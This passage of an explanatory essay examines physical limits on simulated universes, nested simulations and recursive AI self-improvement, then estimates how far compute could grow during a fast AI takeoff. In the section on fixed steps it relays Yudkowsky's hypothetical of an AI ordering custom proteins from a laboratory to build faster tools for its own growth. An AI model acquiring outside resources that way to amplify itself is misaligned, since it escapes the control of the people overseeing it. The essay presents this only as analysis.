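Vazza partly accepts this point. In earlier work, he found that about 4 × 10^16 bits were enough to describe the statistical evolution of the largest structures in the visible universe. That is 108 orders of magnitude fewer than the 3.5 × 10^124 bits he calculates for the same region. He still thinks it implausible that his figures could fall by several orders of magnitude, because an error-free simulation has to include every scale. That may be true of a complete simulation, but Bostrom's argument requires only one that looks right to the people inside it.

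Vazza obtained the low-resolution figure by reducing the full-resolution figure in proportion to the area of the smallest detail. An ordinary three-dimensional grid with cells 1.2 × 10^-23 metres wide would need about 6 × 10^89 cells to fill the Earth, far more than 1.65 × 10^51. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the simulation represents the planet.

The length of the time steps matters just as much. Vazza also tries steps of 10^-20 seconds, roughly the shortest time anyone has measured directly. This speeds up the calculation by about 11 orders of magnitude. By his formulas, a simulated second would then take between three minutes and three and a half hours, although he gives the shorter time as 40 seconds.

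The people inside would not notice that the simulation ran slowly, because a simulated second would feel the same to them however long the host took to compute it. Vazza calculates that running the simulation in real time would require at least 10^66 watts, but the simulators may have no reason to run it that fast.

At 1.3 million years per simulated second, a computer that had been running since the Big Bang would have simulated only about three hours. Running the simulation slowly doesn't reduce the number of operations. If every operation on Vazza's low-resolution Earth erased a bit at 2.7 kelvins, one simulated second would release about 10^60 joules, more than four times the energy in the mass of the Milky Way.

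A reversible computer could avoid most of that heat. Error correction makes erasure unavoidable, but AND operations do not, although Vazza says both do. Even without the heat, the waiting times make a simulation at this resolution useless for any obvious purpose.

Vazza's conclusion applies only to a host universe with the same physics as this one. He also generated a million imaginary universes with random values for constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a low-resolution simulation of Earth could run in real time on roughly the power of one nuclear reactor. The constants in those universes differed from the real ones by orders of magnitude, and he didn't try to determine whether life could exist there.

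Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, doubts that physics can rule out the simulation hypothesis. If people live in a simulation, the physics they observe may be part of it and may differ from the host's physics.

This raises a problem for Bostrom too, because his estimate of posthuman computing power relies on the same observed physics. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if people are not simulated, their evidence about computers is reliable and his argument works, and if they are simulated, the third of his statements is already true. Physical limits therefore matter mainly for what an unsimulated civilisation could build.

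### Can simulators fill in detail on demand?

Bostrom replied to Vazza in the FAQ, saying that critics who assume a complete simulation "miss the point". Computer games draw only what the player can see, and some create new terrain as the player reaches it. He expects a superintelligent AI to be far better at this. Even if complete simulations were possible, the same computer could run a far larger number of simplified ones, so a simulated person would probably be in a simplified one.

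*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) had already concluded from Lloyd's limits that simulators would have to approximate. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint responding to Vazza, proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers require them, much as living things process information.

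In 2026, Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. An accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that simulators would need to reproduce experience rather than physics, so the inside of the Earth wouldn't have to exist in the simulation while nobody was probing it.

The essay also cites research suggesting that people process only about 10 bits per second when they perceive and act. This is weak evidence that simulating experience takes little computation, because most of the computation in Bostrom's estimate is for activity inside the brain, which may take 10^16 operations per second however little information goes in or out.

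Vazza anticipated this kind of objection in the published version of his paper. He accepts that simulating a single mind, with everything else a hallucination, would face no obvious computing limit. But people share a world and compare their observations, so the simulator needs a consistent model of it. He expects physical experiments to require that model to cover the Earth down to very small scales. After the commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he stood by his view and that he had tested only the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

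Vazza doesn't show that experiments would require this much detail. A neutrino detector produces a list of events with times, directions and energies. Simulators could invent a list with the right statistics without following any particle through the Earth. To keep laboratories' results consistent, they would have to store what each had already measured, but the world's scientific records are tiny compared with 10^51 bits.

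Some results would be much harder for the simulators to fake. Suppose people built a large quantum computer and used it to factorise a number too large for any ordinary computer. They could check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the simulators would have to find the real ones.

Bostrom considers a related argument by the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, who showed that an important method of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers breaks down for some of them. He replies that the simulators could use quantum computers too. That seems a good answer, but the host would still have to do the calculation, so the simulation would need more resources as the people inside it did more computing.

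### How many levels fit

According to Bostrom, virtual machines can be stacked "in arbitrarily many steps", so a simulated civilisation might run simulations of its own. A physical computer can support only a limited number of levels.

Suppose the computer at the basement level, the physical world that runs everything else, does C operations per second. Its owners spend a share f of them on simulations, and each simulated operation takes o host operations, where o is the overhead. The simulated world then gets C × f/o operations per second. If every later civilisation uses the same share and has the same overhead, level k gets

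C(f/o)^k operations per second.

Take Bostrom's figure of 10^42 for C, a share of 1% and an overhead of 10. Each level then has a thousandth of the computing power of the one above. A civilisation of ten billion people with brains at 10^16 operations per second needs 10^26 in total:

| Level | Operations per second | Most civilisations it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^39 | 10 trillion |
| 2 | 10^36 | 10 billion |
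| 3 | 10^33 | 10 million |
| 4 | 10^30 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10^27 | 10 |
| 6 | 10^24 | 0 |

The basement computer can therefore support five nested levels. A sixth would have only a hundredth of the computing power that one civilisation needs. The number of levels is log(C/10^26) divided by log(o/f), rounded down, so it depends much more on the share and the overhead than on the size of the basement computer:

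| Share spent on simulations | Overhead | Nested levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 26 |

At a share of 1% and an overhead of 10, each extra level requires a basement computer a thousand times more powerful. A kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second could support eight levels. If a simulated world required as much computation as Vazza's low-resolution Earth, neither machine could run even one level in real time.

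Nesting never adds computing power, because the basement computer does all the work. With an overhead of 10, one operation on level 3 takes ten on level 2, a hundred on level 1 and a thousand in the basement. The simulated operations on all levels together come to

C × (f/o)/(1 − f/o),

or just over 0.1% of C in the example. A simulated civilisation may build what it considers a new supercomputer, but each operation of that machine uses some of the host's existing capacity.

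An overhead below 1 would make each simulated level run faster than the level simulating it. Simulators can achieve this for scenery by leaving out most of the physics, but they can't do it for every possible computer. If any machine could simulate any other machine at twice its own speed, the tenth nested machine would run about a thousand times as fast as the basement computer. With enough levels, a finite machine could exceed any speed limit.

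### Why memory is a firmer limit

A simulation can run slowly if it lacks computing power, but it can't run at all without enough memory, because the host has to store the current state of every active level at the same time.

Vazza cites Sandberg's estimate that a computer the size of Jupiter could hold about 10^47 bits. If each simulated person takes up 10^15 bits, a civilisation of ten billion people needs 10^25. If memory falls a thousandfold per level, as speed does, level 7 has 10^26 bits, enough for ten civilisations, but level 8 has only 10^23, too few for one.

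Level 7 gets 10^21 operations per second, a hundred-thousandth of what simulating one civilisation in real time requires. It could still run if the simulators waited 100,000 years for each simulated year. Waiting therefore increases the number of possible levels from five to seven, but an eighth is impossible however long the simulators wait.

Compression could save some memory. The host might store identical objects once, or keep only a short description of an empty region. But once it has removed all the repetition, every remaining bit must be physically stored in the basement computer.

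### Can a computer simulate itself?

A finite computer can't hold an exact running copy of itself and do anything else as well. For example, a machine with three bits of memory can be in eight different states. An exact copy must be able to represent all eight, so it needs all three bits, which leaves no memory for the program that runs the copy. The same is true of a machine with n bits, because the copy needs n bits and the program needs at least one more.

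The rule applies to a copy that has to handle every state the machine could reach. A computer whose memory is mostly blank could describe its present state briefly and simulate itself for a while. But as the memory filled with data that couldn't be compressed, the copy would run out of space. Guri's argument against a perfect hypervisor relies on a similar shortage of memory.

An exact copy also can't run ahead of the machine that contains it. If it could, the machine could look up what it was about to print and then print something else, which would mean the copy wasn't exact.

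A program can, however, contain a complete description of itself if it is divided into instructions and a block of data that spells out those instructions. The program prints the data once as data and once as instructions, which reproduces its whole text. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that, in general, a program can obtain its own text and calculate with it. It could then simulate its own first thousand steps, though this would take more than a thousand steps.

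The physicist David Wolpert has applied Kleene's theorem to the simulation hypothesis. He assumes that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate how a universe evolves. He proves that such a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. There would then be two identical versions of everyone in that universe. Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. From it he derives limits on what anyone could find out about such simulations.

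Wolpert's result doesn't contradict the argument about the three-bit machine, because a Turing machine has unlimited memory, unlike any physical computer. Self-simulation is therefore logically possible, but a physical computer could do it only partly, or only until its memory ran out.

### Ways to fit in more levels

Simulators could reduce the overhead by running inner programs directly on the host, as virtual machines already do. Suppose the basement computer recognised a simulation on level 3 and ran it without first simulating the machines on levels 1 and 2. The overhead would then apply only once, and level k would get

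C × f^k/o operations per second.

With the same figures as before, this gives seven levels instead of five. The host would have to identify the inner simulation among everything else that the inhabitants' computers were doing. The levels would also become less distinct, because every simulated civilisation would run directly on the basement computer, and one would be inside another only within the simulated history.

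Slowing down time in the inner simulations allows more levels, until memory runs out, but makes the simulations less useful. If each level ran a thousand times slower than the one above, a civilisation would have to wait a million years to watch a thousand years of history one level down. A simulation used for research might take longer than the civilisation lasted.

Simulators would need the least computing power if they stopped simulated civilisations from running simulations. In the example, a level-1 civilisation that supported four further levels would need 10^38 operations per second. Simulators who wanted as many civilisations as possible would prefer to use that computing power to run a trillion civilisations that had no simulations of their own.

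In 2003, Bostrom suggested that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, simulators would probably end a simulation when its inhabitants were about to become posthuman. In the FAQ, he adds that they could instead limit how much computing the inhabitants use, and that ending a simulation needn't mean ending the people in it. Most civilisations might then be "leaf nodes", his term for civilisations that are simulated but never run a genuine simulation of their own. He makes an exception for a basement universe that allows infinite computation.

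### What the limits imply about living in a simulation

The physicist Sean Carroll objected that this picture undermines the argument it came from. As Kipping summarises Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), the argument starts from the assumption that civilisations like ours can simulate conscious beings, but it implies that most civilisations are on the lowest level, where they can't. A typical civilisation should therefore expect to be unable to run such simulations, which contradicts the assumption.

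Carroll also questions whether people should assume that they are typical. He considers this reasonable if the members of a group are nearly alike, but much less so if they vary widely and people already know something about their own situation.

Kipping replies that the contradiction partly disappears if civilisations on the lowest level can still run very detailed simulations, though not conscious ones. People in these civilisations could reasonably guess that conscious simulations were possible and arrive at Bostrom's argument.

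Carroll's objection also depends on why the lowest level can't run simulations. If its world were visibly crude, its physicists would find that powerful computers were impossible there. The physics we know, by contrast, seems to allow machines far more powerful than any yet built. But if the simulators end a civilisation before it uses too much computing, its inhabitants would see the same physics as people in the unsimulated world. The objection is weaker in that case, because the inhabitants couldn't tell from their observations that they were on the lowest level.

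*The View From Ground Level*, a blog post on Slate Star Codex, extends Carroll's idea more speculatively, suggesting that simulators might prevent further nesting by leaving the rules that produce consciousness out of the lowest level. The inhabitants would be conscious because of the physics of the world above, so their scientists could never explain consciousness. The post suggests that our difficulty explaining consciousness could therefore be evidence that we live on the lowest level. This evidence is weak, because consciousness could be hard to explain for many other reasons.

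Kipping's model has a basement civilisation that runs λ simulations. A share p of these run λ simulations each, and this repeats for a fixed number of levels. With λ = 1,000, p = 0.1 and two simulated levels, there are 1,000 simulated worlds on level 1 and 100,000 on level 2, so 99% of all worlds are on the lowest level. In the earlier table, by contrast, level 1 has room for more civilisations than all the other levels together. The number of worlds grows in Kipping's model because he lets the simulations become smaller and cruder at each level, while the table assumes that every civilisation needs the same 10^26 operations per second. On either assumption, most simulated civilisations could not run simulations of their own.

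He then compares two hypotheses. Either some civilisation runs conscious simulations, or none ever does. If N is the number of simulated worlds under the first hypothesis, and q is its probability, then the chance that people live in a simulation is

q × N/(N + 1).

Kipping sets q to one half because he has no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The chance of living in a simulation then stays below 50%, however large N becomes. Accounting for the fact that humanity hasn't yet run such a simulation barely changes the result.

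The formula is useful for correcting the claim, popularised by Elon Musk, that the odds are a billion to one in favour of a simulation. Those odds are based on the number of simulated worlds, assuming that someone runs them. But the 50% limit comes almost entirely from Kipping's choice of q. Someone who thought conscious simulations 90% likely would get an answer close to 90%, and Kipping notes that q could also be lower because the simulation hypothesis is more complicated. Bostrom's view in 2003 was also below 50%, since he recommended dividing belief roughly evenly among his three statements.

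Physical limits affect q more than N. If simulators had to reproduce all the physics of the Earth, the number of operations required would make q very small, at least for a host with the same physics. If they only had to simulate brains and fill in the rest, one planet-sized computer could run human history many thousands of times per second, and the limits would give little reason to lower q.

Both Bostrom and Kipping say that if humanity began running conscious simulations, it should conclude that it was almost certainly simulated too. In Kipping's example, 101 worlds run simulations and only one of them is unsimulated, so the chance of being in that one would be about 1%.

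This conclusion fails if simulators usually prevent nesting. Suppose only one simulated world in 10,000 ever runs simulations of its own. Among 1,000 worlds on level 1, the expected number that do so is 0.1, compared with the one basement world that does. A civilisation that found itself running conscious simulations would then have about a 90% chance of being in the basement.

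## Repeated speed-ups and where physics stops them

Each level of a nested simulation has less computing power than the one above it, but in a repeated speed-up, each step is faster than the last. For example, researchers who run on computers design faster computers, move onto them, and finish the next design sooner. In theory, their speed becomes infinite on a definite date. A physical limit on speed would prevent that, but it would hardly change the timing of the speed-up. Slow steps, such as making a chip, would change the timing much more.

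### Doublings that get shorter

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on computers, the first doubling would take 18 months and leave them thinking twice as fast. The next would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total is

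18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 36 months.

The sum in brackets never passes 2, because each term covers half of the remaining distance.

This version assumes the engineers upgrade only after each doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, their speed after t months would be 1/(1 − t/26) times the original, which becomes infinite at 26 months.

An earlier model used more researchers instead of faster ones. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years if AI systems doubled the size of the research community. He wrote this as two equations:

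dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, including AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. A is set so that prices halve every four years while c is 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have.

| Spending, R | Years until c becomes infinite |
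|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 21.5 |

Cutting spending to a hundredth increases the time to reach infinity less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

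### What the argument assumes

The 36-month total requires every doubling to take the same amount of thinking. If each took 1.5 times as much thinking as the last, the time per doubling would shrink by a quarter at each step instead of a half, and the total would be 72 months. If each took twice as much, every doubling would last 18 months and the speed would never become infinite.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if something else holds back the cycle of improvement.

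Intel has had to spend exponentially more on research to keep improving its chips. But Yudkowsky notes that computing power has doubled faster than the spending, so each doubling has needed less than twice as much research as the last. If researchers sped up along with the chips, the total time for all the doublings would therefore still be finite. However, the doublings were mostly in the number of transistors, which weakens this evidence. Serial speed, which is what would make a researcher think faster, has risen very little since about 2004.

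Solomonoff's version also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so extra copies of an AI wouldn't produce them sooner. That seems too strict as a general rule, since separate teams can explore different ideas at once. But it is a good reason not to treat copies and speed as interchangeable, because a system that thought 100 times faster could still fit a year of sequential work into a few days.

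Progress in chips depends partly on how fast engineers think, which has not changed throughout the history of chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998. He thinks it would not fall to anything like the 1998 rate. The series applies only once the researchers themselves run on the hardware they improve.

### What a ceiling changes

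Present chips are about 6.5 orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, which leaves room for about 21 doublings in efficiency. Suppose that each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, and that the first takes a year. Their speed would become infinite after two years if there were no ceiling, but the Landauer limit stops the process after 21 doublings, about 30 seconds before the two-year mark.

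A much lower ceiling gives almost the same end date. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the present kind of transistor, roughly a 200-fold improvement, allows only seven doublings. The process would then end about six days before the two-year mark. Raising the ceiling to 21 doublings would make the final speed 16,000 times higher but delay the end by only about six days.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defends models that contain infinities with a related point. A curve that levels off at a ceiling can closely follow one that goes to infinity until it gets near the ceiling. The infinite model is then accurate for only a short time, but over an enormous range of capability.

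The timetable is also unrealistic because someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in the 30 seconds that the 21st doubling takes.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Some steps don't get shorter when the researchers think faster. A factory has to process the silicon, an experiment has to run, and a signal has to arrive. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. Suppose a share s of a cycle can't be accelerated, and the rest runs k times faster. The cycle then takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time, so the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

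1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

The speed-up of the whole cycle can't exceed 1/s, however large k becomes. If 5% of the cycle is fixed, thinking ten times faster makes the cycle 6.9 times faster, thinking 100 times faster makes it 16.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking makes it only 20 times faster.

In the example where the first doubling takes a year, 5% is about 18 days. The table shows the effect of fixed steps of different lengths:

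| Fixed time in each doubling | Greatest speed-up of the cycle | Years for 7 doublings | Years for 21 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 day | 365 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 18 days | 20 | 2.24 | 2.95 |
| 3 months | 4 | 3.24 | 6.75 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4.49 | 11.50 |

Three months is still a short time to develop a new chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño took just under 20 months from initial architecture to first chip. If every doubling takes the same time, a higher ceiling also means the process ends later. At three months per doubling, the 14 doublings between the lower and higher ceilings add three and a half years.

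Signal delay is the least important of these fixed steps. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. If nothing else slowed the cycle, doublings would not become shorter than that until the 29th, well above the ceiling of 21.

Ord reaches a more general result by looking at the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Models like Solomonoff's use differential equations, in which every improvement feeds back instantly. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is

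∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If A grows at a rate f(A), it becomes infinite in a finite time when f(A) is A². When f(A) is A log A, A still grows faster than any exponential but takes infinite time to become infinite. Economic models usually make f(A) a power of A, which excludes this second kind of growth.

A loop with a fixed generation time can't reach infinity by any given date, because it will have completed only finitely many cycles. It can still grow extremely fast if each cycle brings a larger gain, since Amdahl's law limits how often the cycle can repeat but not how much each cycle achieves. If a capability measured as 2 squared itself every 18 days, it would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in under three months. Even ordinary doubling every 18 days would give a million-fold increase in a year.

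### Whether the fixed steps could shrink

The share s can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that do their present research tasks with less computing from those that can do more kinds of task. Efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace. Greater capability reduces the number of such tasks. But automating a task removes only the human delay. For example, a robot that loads a furnace doesn't make the silicon crystal grow faster.

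Yudkowsky expects people to invest in speeding up whatever is slowest. He argues that nobody has had much reason to build very fast instruments, because human thinking is usually the slower part. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope.

This shows that many laboratories have spare capacity, but not that they have much. A laboratory that uses its equipment eight hours a day could run at most three times as many experiments before needing more equipment. More equipment would allow more experiments at once, but wouldn't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last.

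Yudkowsky accepts that building better instruments takes far longer than rewriting a program, and that this could slow an AI's growth. He compares this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. About 0.6% of the neutrons in its chain reaction came out late, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons had come out promptly, with the same multiplication per generation, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

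Yudkowsky doubts that the delay would seem long to people outside. He argues that an AI that could predict protein structures might order custom proteins from a laboratory and use them to build much faster tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the prediction problem, but no such tools have followed. That counts somewhat against his argument, although he had a far more capable AI in mind.

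By 2013 he no longer expected faster chips to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing computers than from waiting for a factory to make new chips. The fixed steps in that kind of loop could be much shorter than in one that depends on a factory.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Even without outside delays, physics would limit how short a single step of computation could be. Theorists have imagined a computer that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Such a machine could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can solve it for every program, but this one could run a program for infinitely many steps and then check whether it had stopped.

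A machine made of atoms would fail at about the 62nd step. That step lasts 2 × 10^-19 seconds, which is too short for light to travel from one atom to the next. Smaller components would run into three other limits.

By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a step that takes time t and ends in a new distinguishable state needs an energy of at least πħ/(2t). Each halving of t doubles this minimum, so infinitely many steps would need infinite energy. *The Church-Turing thesis as a guiding principle for physics* replies that no accepted principle forbids a machine from using ever more energy, at least down to some smallest scale. That is a fair reply for the early steps, but the process may still have to stop at that scale.

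*Heat.* If every step erased even one bit, infinitely many steps would release infinite heat. Reversible logic can avoid erasing bits, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the heat from each step grows as a/t, where t is the time the step takes and a depends on the hardware. With Konopik and colleagues' value of a for present electronics, the 62nd step would release about 0.05 joules, some 500 billion times the energy one floating-point operation uses today. Nobody has tested their formula at anywhere near these speeds, but the machine could work only if the heat per step stopped growing as the steps got shorter.

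Gravity also limits how short a step can be. A component has to be small enough for a signal to cross it within one step. As steps get shorter, the component must shrink while the energy inside it grows. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that anything confined to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, would have so much energy that it would collapse into a black hole. Light crosses that length in 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the Planck time, and most physicists consider shorter times meaningless. A machine that keeps halving its step time would reach the Planck time in fewer than 150 steps.

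The energy at that point is only about 3 billion joules, roughly the energy in half a barrel of oil. Gravity stops the machine because that energy has to fit into a tiny space.

Memory also limits what repeated speed-ups can achieve. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so after 2^n steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. Infinitely many steps are therefore useful only with unlimited memory, which the Bekenstein bound rules out for any region of finite size and energy.

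Other proposals slow time for the user instead of speeding up the computer. A traveller could start a long calculation, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return to find that the computer had worked for millions of years. To gain a million years of computing in one year of travel, a one-tonne ship would need about as much energy as a million tonnes of matter contains.

The energy needed grows in proportion to the time gained. Aaronson adds that an exponential gain would need an exponentially large fuel tank, and energy from the far end of the tank would take exponentially long to reach the engine. Hovering close to a black hole has the same drawback, because climbing away takes too much energy.

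General relativity also allows Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, in which a traveller could see the entire infinite history of a computer in a finite time. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), the computer would need infinite memory and infinite running time by its own clock. There is no evidence that our universe contains such a region, and Aaronson expects quantum gravity to rule such regions out at the Planck scale.

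Hogarth argues that nobody should dismiss a theoretical computer just because it doesn't fit into our universe. According to one cosmological theory, the universe will collapse in a few billion years, which would cut off even an ordinary Turing machine mid-calculation. Aaronson answers that theorems about ordinary Turing machines can usually be turned into statements about finite computers, but that it is unclear whether we can learn anything about the physical world from results about infinitely fast machines.

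### Faster thinking and better thinking

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds do the same thinking in less time, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become able to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

Hutter points out that a speed explosion may be unnoticeable to those inside it. If a host computer ran a whole simulated world 1,000 times faster, the inhabitants would not notice, just as they would not notice a slow simulation, because their clocks and computers would speed up along with their thoughts.

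If every doubling takes a year of thinking, progress never seems to accelerate to the inhabitants of such a world. Their clocks show 21 years passing over 21 doublings, while two years pass outside.

The inhabitants would notice the speed-up only when they dealt with the outside world, which would seem to have almost stopped. If they ran at a million times human speed and needed new hardware, an 18-day step in a real factory would seem to take about 50,000 years.

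Speed can still lead to better thinking, because faster researchers may discover better designs for minds sooner. But a model of faster thinking doesn't necessarily describe better thinking. Ord notes that recent economic models often measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, so they describe an explosion in the amount of research labour rather than in intelligence.

### Sandberg's list of limiting factors

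After a workshop on intelligence explosions, Anders Sandberg asked on a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven factors. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) answered each of them in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They assumed that someone had already built a human-level AI that understood its own design.

| Factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
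|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment (two factors) | Governments and companies would compete to fund such an AI, whatever the state of the economy. |
| Slow experiments | A more intelligent experimenter could find quicker ways to get the same information. |
| Complex software | The AI could leave its software alone and run on faster hardware. |
| Scarce hardware | If the AI needed a supercomputer, the start would be slower, but costs would fall. |
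| Bandwidth | Many research problems divide into separate parts, and electronic signals are much faster than nerve signals. |
| Light-speed delay | Nerve signals are so slow that electronics could gain a factor of 1,000 before light mattered. |

They claimed only a rise of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, which they would call an explosion even if it took a century. They thought a million-fold or trillion-fold increase could not be sensibly analyzed.

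Within that range, their answer on light-speed delay holds up well. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a brain could be 375 metres wide, and signals would still cross it in the same subjective time as they cross a brain. They add that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced slow biological signals at exactly the point where the speed of light would limit any faster design.

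Loosemore and Goertzel use a similar argument about experiments. Laboratories today are short of good scientists, so it would be a coincidence if experiments were also already running at their maximum speed. This argument is convincing for a modest speed-up but not for a factor of 1,000. By Amdahl's law, research could run 1,000 times faster only if the steps that can't be accelerated took up less than 0.1% of the present time, or about nine hours in a year. Loosemore and Goertzel describe a thousand years of science arriving in one, on the condition that experiments don't become a significant constraint.

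Their answer on software has the same weakness. Faster hardware is an alternative to better software only if someone can design and manufacture it, which again requires the experiments and the factory.

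## Whether the limits bind during a fast AI takeoff

Physical limits would shape an AI takeoff only if the takeoff reached them before something else slowed it down. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before it reached the limits on Earth, and by about 32 if AI could use all the energy the Sun emits. How soon a takeoff would reach these limits depends on whether it comes from better software, better chips or more chips.

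### Where the 32 orders of magnitude come from

| Route | Room for growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 OOMs | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 OOMs | 18 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 OOMs | 23 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | 9 OOMs | 32 |

The software figure starts from a comparison with people, who use about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime. In March 2025, Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, would take 10^29 FLOP. It assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would be learning with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6, a difference of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

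The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and an AI could learn from much better material than what a person happens to see and hear. The brain is also the product of a blind evolutionary search and had to fit into a body. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for such gains, for a total of 9 to 15, and uses the midpoint of 12.

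The chip figure is the distance to the Landauer limit. The present kind of transistor could cover about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of it. For the number of chips, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now. The two increases multiply to 300,000, or 5.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

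Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, but nobody knows how efficiently a mind could learn, and the range for software spans a factor of a million.

Forethought's ceiling for Earth is also generous, because three thousand times present energy use is about half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would deliver only about 1,100 times present use even if they covered the whole globe. By Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat, solar power at about 330 times present use would warm the Earth by about 6 kelvins. A civilisation that wanted to keep the planet habitable would therefore have to stop about one order of magnitude below Forethought's ceiling.

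### Two inputs that have aged

Forethought's guess for GPT-6's training compute now looks too high. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth trend, the largest training runs of 2026 would have used around 10^27 FLOP, a hundredth of that guess. This would lower the software figure from 12 OOMs to 10, because a model that learns as much from fewer operations has less waste to remove. The correction is uncertain, since good estimates of training size are scarce for models released after 2024, but it is small compared with Forethought's range of six OOMs.

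AI's share of electricity has probably risen too. Forethought assumed that AI used 10–20% of data-centre power. Even if AI now used all of it, the room for growth would shrink by a factor of five to ten. That is at most one order of magnitude, or about three years of growth if AI's power use doubled every year.

### Critics who expect a much lower ceiling

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a PhD in computational neuroscience, puts the upper limit of AI at roughly one extremely intelligent person who could keep all human knowledge in mind. This is a limit on ability, so better software might still run many copies of such a mind, or run it faster. But such a limit would rule out most of what people fear or hope for from a takeoff.

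The essay argues that the largest gains in algorithms come early. Programmers went from BubbleSort in 1956 to the much faster QuickSort in 1959, and sorting has improved only slightly since. Extra computing power helps only if there is more data to learn from, and AI has already learned from much of the best text. To learn more, it would have to discover new things by experiment, which is slow and, in many fields, getting harder. Finally, the world is too unpredictable for even a far more intelligent mind to plan very far ahead.

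Commenters replied that people learn from much less data than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. They also pointed out that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, neither of which would constrain an AI. The essay's author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest, but suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. This is also a fair objection to Forethought's estimate, because its figure of 10^24 FLOP covers only one lifetime.

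Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It cites forecasts that Moore's law would end by around 2025 and that high-quality text would run out within a year. Forethought has since looked for data shortages that could stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and was sceptical that any would. The essay's point about experiments has held up better, although it applies more to how fast an AI could learn than to how much it could eventually know.

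### Better software on the same hardware

In a software-only takeoff, AI improves its own programs while the chips stay the same. This need not increase energy use, and a 100-megawatt data centre can't use more than 100 megawatts however good its software becomes. Better programs may keep the chips busier, which would use a little more power, but the site can already supply it. Neither the Landauer limit nor the power supply would stop this kind of takeoff, so how far it can go depends on algorithms.

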